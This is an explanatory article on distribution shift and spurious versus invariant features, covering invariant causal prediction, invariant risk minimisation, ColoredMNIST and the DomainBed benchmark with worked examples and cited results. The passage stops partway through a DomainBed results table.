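# Invariant features, spurious correlations and out-of-distribution generalisation: the arguments and the tests

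## What distribution shift, spurious features and invariant features are

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. The standard theory of machine learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same joint probability distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X (such as photographs or X-ray scans) and labels Y (such as species or diagnoses). When this assumption fails, accuracy often drops, sometimes by a lot. Researchers who study this drop call their field domain generalisation or out-of-distribution generalisation, and they disagree about what a model should learn to avoid it.

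The stock example is a cow on a beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, showed three photographs of cows with the labels a commercial image tagger gave them. For a cow in a pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, it returned "water", "beach" and "seashore", but no animal. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned this example into a thought experiment in which a neural network learns to tell cows from camels. Most of its training pictures show cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, so it can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on cows on sandy beaches.

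That network is hypothetical, but Beery and colleagues also tested a real one. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten camera traps (fixed cameras triggered by motion or heat) in the American Southwest, then tested it at the same ten locations and at nine new ones. It got 19.06% of the animal pictures wrong at the old locations and 41.04% at the new ones, so its in-distribution (ID) accuracy was about 81% and its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy about 59%. The overall mix of species was similar in both groups of locations, so it probably does not explain the gap. Scenery does not seem to explain all of it either. When the researchers cropped each picture to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the ratio between them rose slightly. Cropping does not remove differences in lighting or viewing angle. Researchers still use the dataset to test geographical shift, for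 instance in *WildIng* (2026).

### Environments and ordinary training

Each camera location is an environment, or domain: a source of data with its own joint distribution P_e(X, Y), where e names the source. A hospital can be an environment, and so can a country or a year. The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there,

R_e(f) = E_e[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where the loss ℓ measures how bad a prediction is. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is simply the error rate.

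Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the examples from all the training environments and looks for the f with the lowest average loss on the pool. Pooling discards the record of which environment each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues regard this as the root of the problem, because that record is the only evidence in the data about which patterns stay the same when the environment changes.

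A small calculation shows how ERM handles the cow example. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common and that a model can see two features. One is the background, grass or sand. The other is the output of a crude shape detector, which is right 75% of the time in every environment and whose mistakes are unrelated to the background. In the first training environment, 80% of the animals stand on their usual background (cows on grass, camels on sand), and in the second, 90% do. In a pool with equal numbers from each, the background gives the right answer 85% of the time. When the two features disagree, the odds favour the background by nearly two to one, so the rule with the fewest errors on the pool uses only the background. Its ID accuracy is 85%. On a beach where only 20% of the animals stand on their usual background, its accuracy falls to 20%, while a rule that used only the shape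 would still get 75%. This drop doesn't require a bug or failed optimisation, since ERM found the best rule for its training data.

### Invariant and spurious features

The two features differ in a way that one can write down. Let Z be a feature, meaning anything computed from the input. Z is invariant over a set of environments if

P_e(Y | Z = z) is the same for every environment e in the set and every value z.

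In the example, the probability of a cow given a "cow" vote from the shape detector is 0.75 in both training environments and on the beach. The probability of a cow given grass is 0.8 in the first training environment, 0.9 in the second and 0.2 on the beach. In the rest of this discussion, a spurious feature is one that, like grass, predicts the label in training but whose relation to the label can change.

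Arjovsky and colleagues use a version of the definition that compares only the expected value of Y given the feature. The two versions are equivalent when the label has two values. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) defines invariance as a conditional independence. A set of features is invariant if, once those features are known, the environment an example came from gives no further information about its label.

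Invariance is defined relative to a list of environments. Every feature is invariant over a single environment, and a feature that is invariant across two training environments can fail to be invariant once a third is added. Kühne and colleagues note that even infinite data from the training environments would not rule this out. Invariance also does not imply usefulness. For example, using the empty set of features amounts to guessing from the base rate, but the empty set is invariant whenever the base rate is constant across environments.

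### Three meanings of "spurious"

Much of the argument in this field is hard to follow because writers use "spurious" in at least three senses. It can mean that a correlation is not causal, which is the meaning in statistics. It can mean that the correlation is unstable, changing from one environment to the next. Or it can mean that the correlation is harmful, in that a model that uses it has lower OOD accuracy than it would without it.

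*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviews how 287 machine-learning papers use the word "spurious". Only 12 of them (4%) relied on a causal definition. The most common definition, found in 126 papers, was that a correlation is spurious if it fails to generalise to unseen data, which does not distinguish being unstable from being harmful to accuracy. Papers also called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task (104 papers), did social or ethical harm (80), or would not be used by a human (53), and many combined several of these ideas. Social harm is different from harm to accuracy. For example, mentions of minority groups online are consistently correlated with abuse, but a filter that relies on this correlation will censor innocent posts.

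Non-causal correlations have several origins. Some arise by chance and disappear with more data. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, distinguish two others: a common cause of the feature and the label, and conditioning on a common effect of both, as when two unrelated traits become correlated among selected cases. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the correlation between cows and pasture to selection, since it reflects where people take pictures.

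A correlation can be stable even when neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night don't affect each other, but the phase of the moon drives both. Because it will continue to do so, a model that predicted tides from night-time brightness might do reasonably well.

In a more practical example, a disease causes a rash. The rash does not cause the disease, so hiding it with a cream does not cure the patient. A statistician would not call the link spurious, because the disease does cause the rash, but a rule that admits only causes of the label would still exclude the rash. If the disease is equally common at every hospital and produces the rash at the same rate everywhere, the probability of disease given rash is also the same everywhere. The rash is then an invariant and useful feature, even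 though it is not causal.

A change in prevalence alone can make a feature fail the test for invariance. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency while P(Y | X) stays fixed. Under label shift, the labels change in frequency while P(X | Y) stays fixed, which is the natural assumption when the label causes the input. The paper's example is a cough during a pneumonia epidemic. Suppose 90% of people with pneumonia cough and 10% of people without it do. If 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a coughing patient has it with a probability of about 0.9%. If 5% of patients have it, that probability rises to 32%. The cough fails the test because P(Y | X) has changed, even though pneumonia causes coughs exactly as before. This problem disappears only when the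 feature completely determines the label. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that both assumptions can hold at once in this limiting case.

Invariance is a property of sets of features rather than of single features, which offers a partial solution. Suppose the epidemic works by raising people's exposure to an infection, and the hospital records exposure. Then the probability of pneumonia given the cough alone changes between environments, but the probability given both exposure and cough does not. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019) gives a general way to construct such a set, called the stable blanket. It contains the causes of the label, those effects of the label that the environment does not disturb (directly or through something upstream), and the other causes of those effects. Kühne and colleagues proved that predicting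 from the stable blanket is never worse than predicting from the causes alone, in any environment. The proof assumes that we know the causal graph and that the environment does not act directly on the label, so the result cannot be applied directly to pixels. It does show that requiring features to be causal differs from requiring them to be invariant, and that the causal requirement can discard information without any benefit.

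An unstable feature can also improve predictions in every environment. The cough was unstable, but in both scenarios a coughing patient was more likely to be ill than one without a cough, so a doctor who refused to ask about coughs would do worse in January and in August. Kühne and colleagues construct a stronger example, in which the label is a fair coin flip. One feature copies the label, either perfectly or with a probability p (below one half) of an error, and a second feature records which of the two modes applied. The environment can interfere with the second feature, and as a result no set of features is invariant except the empty set. A predictor that insists on invariance must therefore guess one half each time, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. A predictor that uses both features has an error of at most p(1 − p) in every environment, which is 0.09 for p = 0.1.

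### Average and worst-case performance

Whether a feature harms OOD accuracy depends on which other distributions one has in mind, and on how one adds up the results. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, set out the two usual answers side by side. Average performance needs a probability distribution Q over environments:

R_avg(f) = E_{e∼Q}[R_e(f)].

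Worst-case performance needs only a set 𝓔 of possible environments:

R_worst(f) = max_{e∈𝓔} R_e(f).

These can rank two models in opposite orders. For example, we could test the background rule and the shape rule from the cow example in three new environments, where 95%, 90% and 55% of the animals stand on their usual background. These numbers are also made up.

| Test environment | Error of the background rule | Error of the shape rule |
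|---|---|---|
| Dairy country (95% on usual background) | 5% | 25% |
| Mixed farmland (90%) | 10% | 25% |
| Coast (55%) | 45% | 25% |
| Average, equal weights | 20% | 25% |
| Worst case | 45% | 25% |

The background rule has the lower average error but the higher worst-case error. If the coast supplies more than about 47% of the pictures, with the rest split evenly, the shape rule has the lower error on both measures. The same is true if the coast is replaced by the earlier beach, where only 20% of the animals stand on their usual background, because the background rule's average error then rises to about 32%. The dispute over spurious features is therefore partly about how often the correlation breaks, and whether it reverses or only weakens. In a simulation by Kühne and colleagues, where an opponent manipulates one of the inputs, the predictor that used every available variable did well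 while the manipulation was weak, but its error rose steeply as the manipulation grew.

A model with a good average can still do badly in a large share of environments, and Q is usually unknown. Optimising for the worst case tends to produce overcautious models that guard against unlikely events, and this is impossible without some restriction on 𝓔, because the training data cover only a few of its members. As a compromise, Eastwood and colleagues propose minimising the error that a model stays under with probability α over environments. If the environments in the table are weighted equally, the background rule scores better for any α up to two thirds (5% or 10%, depending on α, against 25%) and worse above that (45% against 25%).

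A claim that invariant features "generalise better" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the environments and the measure. The benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020) scores a classifier of satellite images by its accuracy in its worst region, and one model there was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. Tests of methods against spurious correlations typically report accuracy on the worst group, as Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) explain in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*. But Bell and Wang found that papers that appeal to generalisation in the abstract rarely specify the distributions to which a model should generalise. They also observe that requiring a model to generalise to all distributions would make every correlation spurious, because every correlation fails in some distribution.

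Researchers hold three competing positions on what to do about spurious features. The first is that a model should rely only on invariant features, which is the aim of invariant risk minimisation and related methods. The second is that a model should rely on many different spurious features, for instance by averaging several models in an ensemble, so that the failure of any one correlation has little effect on its predictions. The third is that ordinary training already learns the useful features, but the model weights them badly when it makes its prediction.

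## The argument for relying only on invariant features

The case for using only invariant features starts from how labels come about. In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, and the direct causes of the label Y are its parents. Write X_PA for the parents and suppose that

Y = g(X_PA, ε),

where ε is random noise that is independent of the parents. The function g and the distribution of ε make up the mechanism that produces the label. The argument has four premises:

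1. The mechanism is the same in every environment, whatever else changes.
2. The model can observe all the parents, or recover them from its input.
3. Test environments can change everything else without limit.
4. The goal is to minimise the worst-case error.

So no predictor has a lower worst-case error than the best one that uses only the parents. Statisticians call that predictor minimax optimal because it minimises the maximum error.

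The causal argument assumes a fixed mechanism, an idea economists have discussed since the 1940s under the name of autonomy. As Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) state it in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, the assumption is that if we interfere with any variables other than the label, the distribution of the label given all its direct causes does not change. For example, if a hospital opens a branch in a more crowded city, its patients' exposure to an infection may rise, but the chance that a given exposure makes someone ill should stay about the same. The assumption does not guarantee that the relationship between the label and its effects will stay the same, as the cough example showed.

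### Why the parents are minimax optimal

Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with three variables, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Writing N(0, v) for Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance v, the equations are

X₁ = N(0, σ²), Y = X₁ + N(0, σ²), X₂ = Y + N(0, 1).

The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Because X₂ is almost a copy of Y, ERM with a linear model and squared loss puts most of the weight on X₂. With equal amounts of data from each environment, the learned predictor is 0.06·X₁ + 0.94·X₂, and its mean squared error is below 1 in both. Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives errors of 10 and 20.

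On the training distributions, the predictor that uses only the cause, X₁, does worse than the ERM predictor. Suppose, however, that something fixes X₂ at one million in a test environment. The ERM predictor's squared error rises to almost 10¹², while the error of the predictor that uses only X₁ stays the same. Since X₂ can take any value, every linear predictor that gives it a non-zero weight has an unbounded worst-case error.

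In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) prove a general version of the result for squared loss that does not depend on linear models or infinite errors. Let S be an invariant set of features, such as the parents, and let N be all the other features. The proposed predictor is f_S(x) = E[Y | X_S = x_S], the average label given the features in S. Let f be any other predictor and Q any permitted environment.

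1. Build a new environment P that keeps the joint distribution of X_S and Y from Q, but draws X_N independently of both.
2. P is also permitted, because the distribution of Y given X_S has not changed.
3. In P, X_N contains no information about Y, so no predictor beats f_S there: R_P(f) ≥ R_P(f_S).
4. Since f_S ignores X_N, it has the same error in both environments: R_P(f_S) = R_Q(f_S).

For every environment Q, then, there is an environment P where the rival does at least as badly as f_S does in Q, so the rival's worst case cannot be better than f_S's. In the cow example, P corresponds to swapping the landscapes between photographs at random. No rule can get more than 75% of those photographs right, and the shape rule gets 75% in every environment.

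These steps use only the invariance of S, and causality matters because it supplies an invariant set. The proof works even when S is empty and the base rate is constant, in which case it shows that guessing from the base rate is optimal against environments that preserve nothing else. Optimality is always relative to a set of environments, and the parents are the right choice when only the label's mechanism is sure to stay the same. If some effects of the label are also undisturbed, the stable blanket described earlier includes them and can do better. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) considers environments that leave some of the other mechanisms intact as well. Using every stable feature is then minimax optimal if the causal graph meets a certain condition; otherwise, a smaller subset may have a lower worst-case error.

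### What fails without each premise

If the mechanism changes, f_S is no longer the best predictor in the shuffled environment, and the third step of the proof fails. A new strain of an infection, for instance, could change the mechanism by making people ill at levels of exposure that used to be harmless. Arjovsky and colleagues allow some changes. They require only that the average label given the parents stays the same and that the noise stays within a finite range, which is why σ² can vary in their example. But training data cannot confirm that the premise holds in unseen environments, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that nobody can prove anything substantial about those environments without such an assumption.

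An unobserved parent of Y can make the relationship between Y and an observed parent unstable. Suppose that Y = X₁ + H and that the model cannot see H. If H is independent of X₁ and has the same distribution everywhere, it only adds noise. But suppose H equals 0.5·X₁ plus noise in training and −0.5·X₁ plus noise at test. The best slope for predicting Y from X₁ is 1.5 in training and 0.5 at test. X₁ is therefore not an invariant feature, even though it is a direct cause of Y and its effect on Y never changes. The set of observed parents does not satisfy the condition on S with which the proof begins. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt list observing all parents among the theory's assumptions, and they think typical tabular datasets are unlikely to meet those assumptions.

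If the other variables can change only within limits, the shuffled environment P may not be possible, in which case it cannot be used in the proof. In the three-variable example, suppose the test environment has σ² = 10 and adds a constant to X₂ instead of fixing it at a million. The ERM predictor still has the lower error if the constant is below about 3.2, which is a sizeable shift for a variable with a standard deviation of 4.6.

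Finding one environment where a rival predictor does badly does not show that relying on invariant features gives better average performance. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analysed a model in which X₂ = γ·Y + noise and each environment draws its own value of γ at random. If γ is zero on average, X₂ is as likely to mislead as to help, and leaving it out gives an average error at least as low as pooling does. If γ has a non-zero average, their guarantee holds only when γ varies enough between environments. When it varies little, pooling can have the lower average error. Pooling also has an advantage when there are many training environments, because if they were a very large random sample of the environments where the model will be used, ERM would minimise the average error by construction.

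Gene-deletion experiments come closer than most real data to the drastic changes the argument assumes. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues predicted the activity of one gene from that of others, using measurements from normal cells and from cells in which experimenters had intervened on a gene. They then tested the predictions on held-out interventions. In 39 problems the held-out intervention was on a cause of the target gene, and pooling worked well, as the theory predicts. In 269 others the intervention was on a gene that was correlated with the target but not a cause of it. In these problems, pooling made more severe mistakes than a predictor restricted to features that had passed a test of invariance. On a dataset of schools, however, the restricted predictor did about as well as pooling, perhaps because the schools did not differ much.

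### Testing sets of features

In practice we rarely know the parents. Peters and colleagues look for them with invariant causal prediction. For every subset of the features, this method tests whether a regression of the label on that subset has the same coefficients and error distribution in all environments. A quick version fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. Because the set of parents must pass the test, the method rejects the subsets that fail and returns the features shared by all the remaining subsets.

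This example again uses X₁ → Y → X₂, but all the noise variances are 1 in the first environment. In the second, X₁ has a variance of 4. In the third, the noise in X₂ has a variance of 4. The table shows the best linear predictor and its mean squared error for each subset.

| Features used | Environment 1 | Environment 2 (X₁ varies more) | Environment 3 (X₂ is noisier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Error 2 | Error 5 | Error 2 |
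| X₁ | X₁, error 1 | X₁, error 1 | X₁, error 1 |
| X₂ | 0.67·X₂, error 0.67 | 0.83·X₂, error 0.83 | 0.33·X₂, error 1.33 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5·X₁ + 0.5·X₂, error 0.5 | 0.5·X₁ + 0.5·X₂, error 0.5 | 0.8·X₁ + 0.2·X₂, error 0.8 |

With data from the first two environments, the only subsets that pass the test are X₁ alone and X₁ with X₂. They have only X₁ in common, so the method correctly returns X₁. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues want good predictions rather than a list of causes, so they choose the passing subset with the lowest error, which here contains both features. Compared with using X₁ alone, this halves the error in the first two environments but raises it from 1 to 1.25 in the third. If the training data had included the third environment, the test would have rejected the larger subset.

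The method of Peters and colleagues is guaranteed to identify a false cause at most 5% of the time if each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant subset at most 5% of the time. Under that condition, the set of true parents passes its test with a probability of at least 95%, and whenever it does, the features common to all passing subsets must be among the parents.

Because the method is cautious, it often returns few features or none. With only one environment, the empty set is never rejected, so the method returns nothing. Adding environments can only increase the number of identifiable causes. Peters and colleagues proved that, in linear Gaussian models, all the label's parents are identifiable if each variable other than the label is the target of its own intervention and that intervention changes the variable's distribution. In some graphs, a single intervention on the right parent is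 enough.

The number of subsets is also a problem, because thirty features have over a billion. Users must first discard most of the candidate features or limit the size of the subsets. The approach makes little sense for photographs, because no subset of the pixels is the set of causes. A method for images has to construct the relevant features first.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learns a representation Φ, a function that turns the input into features, and a classifier w that predicts the label from those features. Arjovsky and colleagues define it as the following problem:

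minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: w minimises R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e.

Here w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. The problem has two levels, because checking the constraint means solving a separate minimisation in each environment. The constraint requires that, with the representation held fixed, retraining the classifier on any single environment would not improve it there. A representation that contains only the background of the cow pictures fails, because the best estimate of the probability of a cow on grass is 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other. A representation that contains only the shape passes. An empty representation can also pass, but it predicts badly, so minimising the sum of the risks rules it out.

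Minimising the largest error among the training environments does not guarantee good worst-case performance over all environments. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, it amounts to ERM with different weights on the environments. In their three-variable example, every such weighting gives X₂ a coefficient between 0.91 and 0.95, so the worst-case error over all environments is still unbounded.

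Solving the two-level problem directly is hard, so they propose a practical version called IRMv1:

minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_{w|w=1.0} R_e(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ.

Φ is now the whole predictor, and R_e(Φ) is its ordinary training loss in environment e. The remaining w is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies the predictor's output. The gradient ∇ measures how quickly the loss in environment e would change if we scaled all the outputs up or down slightly. If it is zero, then for the usual convex losses no rescaling would lower the loss in that environment. The penalty is the squared size of the gradient, so it is positive whenever the gradient is not zero, and λ sets its weight relative to the loss.

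Suppose a model in the cow example uses only the background and is 85% confident in each answer, which matches its accuracy on the pooled data. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient is 1.73 × (0.85 − p), where p is the share of animals on their usual background. It is +0.087 in the first environment, where the model is overconfident, and −0.087 in the second, where it is underconfident. ERM adds the two gradients, so they cancel and training does not move the model away from the background. IRMv1 squares them before adding, so both count towards the penalty. The penalty totals only about 0.015, while the background model's loss is about 0.28 lower than the shape model's. The shape model therefore scores better only when λ is above about 19.

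The classifier can be frozen at 1 because the representation can absorb any rescaling. If w were free, a model could shrink the penalty by making Φ smaller and w larger without changing its predictions. Arjovsky and colleagues also tried penalising the distance between w and the best classifier for each environment, but that penalty jumps at the invariant solution, which makes it hard to minimise by gradual steps. They proved that checking a single scaling factor is enough for linear models, but a non-linear predictor can pass this check without being invariant.

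IRM needs at least two environments, because the best ERM solution for a single environment already satisfies the constraint. The environments must also have different distributions, so splitting one dataset at random does not help. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that for linear models with d input variables and a representation of rank r (roughly, the number of independent features it keeps), invariance across the training environments implies invariance across all environments if there are more than d − r + d/r training environments and they differ in a sufficiently general way. With ten inputs and a representation of rank five, that means at least eight training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues consider this requirement pessimistic, because two or three environments were enough in their experiments. They had no such theorem for non-linear models.

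### ColoredMNIST

The best-known test of IRM is ColoredMNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They made each example in three steps:

1. Give the image a preliminary label of 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip this label with a probability of 25% to get the final label.
3. Colour the digit red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the colour with a probability that depends on the environment. The probability is 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

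The shape of the digit therefore gives the right label 75% of the time in all three environments. The colour gives the right label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but 10% at test. The training probabilities are the same as in the cow example, with the colour in place of the landscape.

Colour beats shape in training because it is chosen from the final label, after some labels have been flipped, so it contains information about the flips that shape lacks. When the two disagree in the pooled training data, the odds favour the colour by nearly two to one, as they favoured the background in the cow example. Even in the first environment, where the colour is less reliable, the colour alone is right in 20% of all cases and the shape alone in 15%. To make the fewest errors in training, a model should therefore always follow the colour, however well it can read digits.

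Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks ten times with each method. The table gives the mean accuracy and its standard deviation. The last two rows are theoretical values.

| Method | Accuracy in the training environments | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% ± 0.2 | 17.1% ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8% ± 0.9 | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% ± 0.2 | 73.0% ± 0.4 |
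| Ideal invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

ERM's training accuracy was slightly higher than 85%, the most that any rule could achieve on new images from the same environments, so the network probably memorised some of the noisy labels. Its test accuracy was far below chance, though higher than the 10% of a pure colour rule. Compared with ERM, IRM was about 50 percentage points more accurate at test and about 17 points less accurate in training. Its test accuracy was still 6 points below that of the network trained without colour, but IRM was given no information about which feature to ignore. Arjovsky and colleagues found that IRM's predictions were only approximately invariant.

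The experiment shows that IRM can find an invariant feature when the premises hold, but not that they hold elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues made the shape visible, kept its relation to the label fixed, and reversed the relation between colour and label. They also added the label noise, without which the shape would predict the label perfectly and the colour would add nothing. They think that ERM has a good chance of succeeding when people label images consistently, because the pixels then nearly determine the label in every environment. They expect invariance to matter more when the label comes from another source, for example when a model predicts the result of a biopsy from an X-ray.

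### When IRM is provably optimal

The original paper did not prove that solving the two-level problem minimises the worst-case error in general. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, supplied a proof under stated conditions. They split the input into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and allowed every environment in which the distribution of Y given X₁ is the same. This is the same set of environments as in the minimax proof, and it does not require linear relations or a particular causal graph. Every solution of the two-level problem then minimises the worst-case error if:

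- every representation that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across all environments;
- the training environments together cover all possible values of X₁;
- the representation has more dimensions than X₁;
- for squared loss, the probability density of Y given X₁ is continuous, or, for cross-entropy loss, at least two labels are possible for every value of X₁.

A designer can satisfy the condition on dimensions by choosing a large enough representation. The first condition is much harder to satisfy, because it requires the training environments to expose every correlation that could break. Toyota and Fukumizu note that researchers know how to guarantee this only for simple models, such as the linear ones above, and they leave the general case open. Their theorem also assumes an exact solution to the two-level problem, so it does not cover IRMv1.

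## Why methods for learning invariant features often fail

The minimax proof shows which predictor is best when its premises hold, but not whether a training method will find it. The main objections to IRM concern the method rather than the predictor it aims to find. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, 2020) consider invariant causal prediction promising but argue that IRM often does no better at it than ERM.

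### Too few environments

Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse a model in which each example has a label y, equal to +1 or −1, and two groups of hidden features:

z_c = y·μ_c + noise, z_e = y·μ_e + noise.

The invariant features z_c have the same mean and noise level in every environment, while the mean and noise level of the spurious features z_e depend on the environment e. The learner receives only an input computed from both sets of features, though in principle it could recover them. It also has unlimited data, so any failure comes from the objective and not from small samples.

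In the linear case, IRM's success depends on whether the number of training environments, E, exceeds the number of spurious dimensions, d_e. If it does, then, barring coincidences, every useful representation that satisfies IRM's constraint uses no spurious features. If it doesn't, and the spurious means are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor. IRM minimises the training loss subject to the constraint, so it ranks that representation above the invariant one.

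Suppose two spurious features, background and lighting, each have noise with a variance of 1. Their means are (2, 1) in the first training environment and (1, 2) in the second. Neither feature is invariant, but their sum has a mean of 3 in both environments, so it passes the test for invariance. If there is also one invariant feature with a mean and variance of 1, a predictor that uses it together with the sum gets about 1% of training examples wrong, while a predictor that uses the invariant feature alone gets 16% wrong. In a test environment where the spurious means are (−2, −1), the predictor that uses the sum gets about 93% wrong, and the other still gets 16% wrong. A third training environment with means (1, 1) would have prevented this, because no weighted combination of the two spurious features has the same mean in all three.

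The sum would get only about 2% of training examples wrong even without the invariant feature. More generally, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that when E is at most d_e, there is a predictor that uses no invariant features, satisfies the constraint, and makes fewer errors than the best invariant predictor in every environment where the combined spurious signal is strong enough.

If five of ten input dimensions are spurious, six training environments are both necessary and sufficient for learning the invariant features, whereas the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues shows only that eight are sufficient. Photographs probably have many more than five spurious dimensions, but the commonly used photo datasets provide only three to five training environments.

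### Predictors that only look invariant

A non-linear model can satisfy IRM's penalty almost perfectly without being invariant. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct one as follows:

1. In the space of spurious features, draw a ball around the mean of each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all its examples.
2. Inside the balls, use only the invariant features.
3. Outside the balls, use all the features, weighted as ERM would weight them.

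On the training data, this predictor is almost identical to the ideal one. If the noise has a variance of 1, the share of training examples outside the balls is at most

exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8),

where ε > 1 sets the size of the balls. With 100 spurious dimensions and ε = 2, that is about four examples in a million. The penalty in IRMv1 shrinks with the square of this share, and on the few remaining examples the predictor has a lower loss than the ideal one, so the objective may even favour it. In a test environment far from all the training environments, however, nearly every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious correlations are also strongly reversed there, its error rate can exceed 97%.

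This proves that a bad solution exists but doesn't show that training finds it. The construction also needs environments that barely overlap, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* It would not work on ColoredMNIST, where every combination of digit and colour appears in both training environments, so a model has no unfamiliar region in which to behave differently. The result still shows why Toyota and Fukumizu had to assume that invariance across the training environments extends to all the others.

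### Where the practical version differs from IRM

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that adding environments does not fix. They reduced ColoredMNIST to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. In their example, the digit predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in every environment. The colour does so 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, and 10% at test. The digit, which is the invariant feature, is therefore the stronger predictor, unlike in the original ColoredMNIST.

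The table compares ERM with full IRM and the practical version of IRM, which checks only a single scaling factor. Labels are +1 or −1, outputs are shown for a digit that indicates +1, and the loss is half the squared error.

| Method | Output if the colour agrees | Output if the colour disagrees | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
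| Practical IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical version relies on the colour more than ERM does, because the scaling check averages over all inputs in each environment and opposite errors cancel. In the first environment, the correct outputs are 0.95 when the colour agrees and 0.38 when it disagrees. The learned predictor is slightly overconfident when the colour agrees and underconfident when it disagrees, so rescaling all its outputs would not help. The same balance holds in the second environment. Adding any number of training environments in which the colour is right more than 72% of the time leads to the same predictor. A stronger penalty does not help either, because raising λ in IRMv1 gradually moves the solution from ERM's to this worse one.

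The damage in this example is to confidence rather than accuracy, since all three predictors follow the digit and are right 90% of the time at test. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on the corresponding images, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1 was more clearly worse than ERM when the network processed shape and colour separately, a setup closer to the two-bit model.

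In a second example, there are two invariant predictors, and the full version of IRM selects the one with the higher worst-case loss. Each predictor uses one feature, whose relation to the label is fixed. But the second feature is sometimes zero, and therefore uninformative, and how often this happens depends on the environment. If it is rarely zero in training, IRM selects the predictor that uses it. That predictor's loss can then rise to almost 0.50 in other environments, which is the loss of always predicting zero, while the other predictor's loss is 0.47 in every environment. The example shows that a fixed relation between a feature and the label does not guarantee a fixed loss, though it does not compare IRM with ERM.

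Sampling noise can also make the method fail in practice. Kamath and colleagues took three training environments in which the practical version works and shifted the error rates by at most half a percentage point, as a finite sample might. No useful predictor then satisfied the constraint exactly, and the method returned zero for every input. A softer penalty can tolerate such noise, but there is no established principle for choosing its strength.

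### DomainBed and the choice of settings

Two of the four people who proposed IRM also ran the best-known test of whether it works on ordinary images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a test suite called DomainBed and used it to train 45,900 networks. They compared ERM with eight other algorithms on seven datasets:

- ColoredMNIST and Rotated MNIST, where the environments are colour schemes and angles of rotation;
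- PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, where they are styles of image such as photographs, cartoons and sketches;
- VLCS, where they are four older collections of photographs;
- Terra Incognita, where they are four of the camera-trap locations of Beery and colleagues.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested the networks on each environment in turn, after training them on the rest. For every algorithm and test environment, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the strength of the penalty, and they repeated the whole study three times. On all datasets except the MNIST ones, they started from ResNet-50, a large image network already trained on the ImageNet collection.

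Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected the best of the 20 runs by three rules. For the first, they chose the run with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments. For the second, they left out one training environment at a time, measured the accuracy on it, and retrained with the settings that did best on average. For the third, they used labelled examples from the test environment. They call this third rule an oracle and don't consider it a valid way to compare methods, because the test environment is supposed to be unknown.

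| Rule for selecting a run | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Highest average | ERM, ColoredMNIST | IRM, ColoredMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 52.0% | 51.8% |
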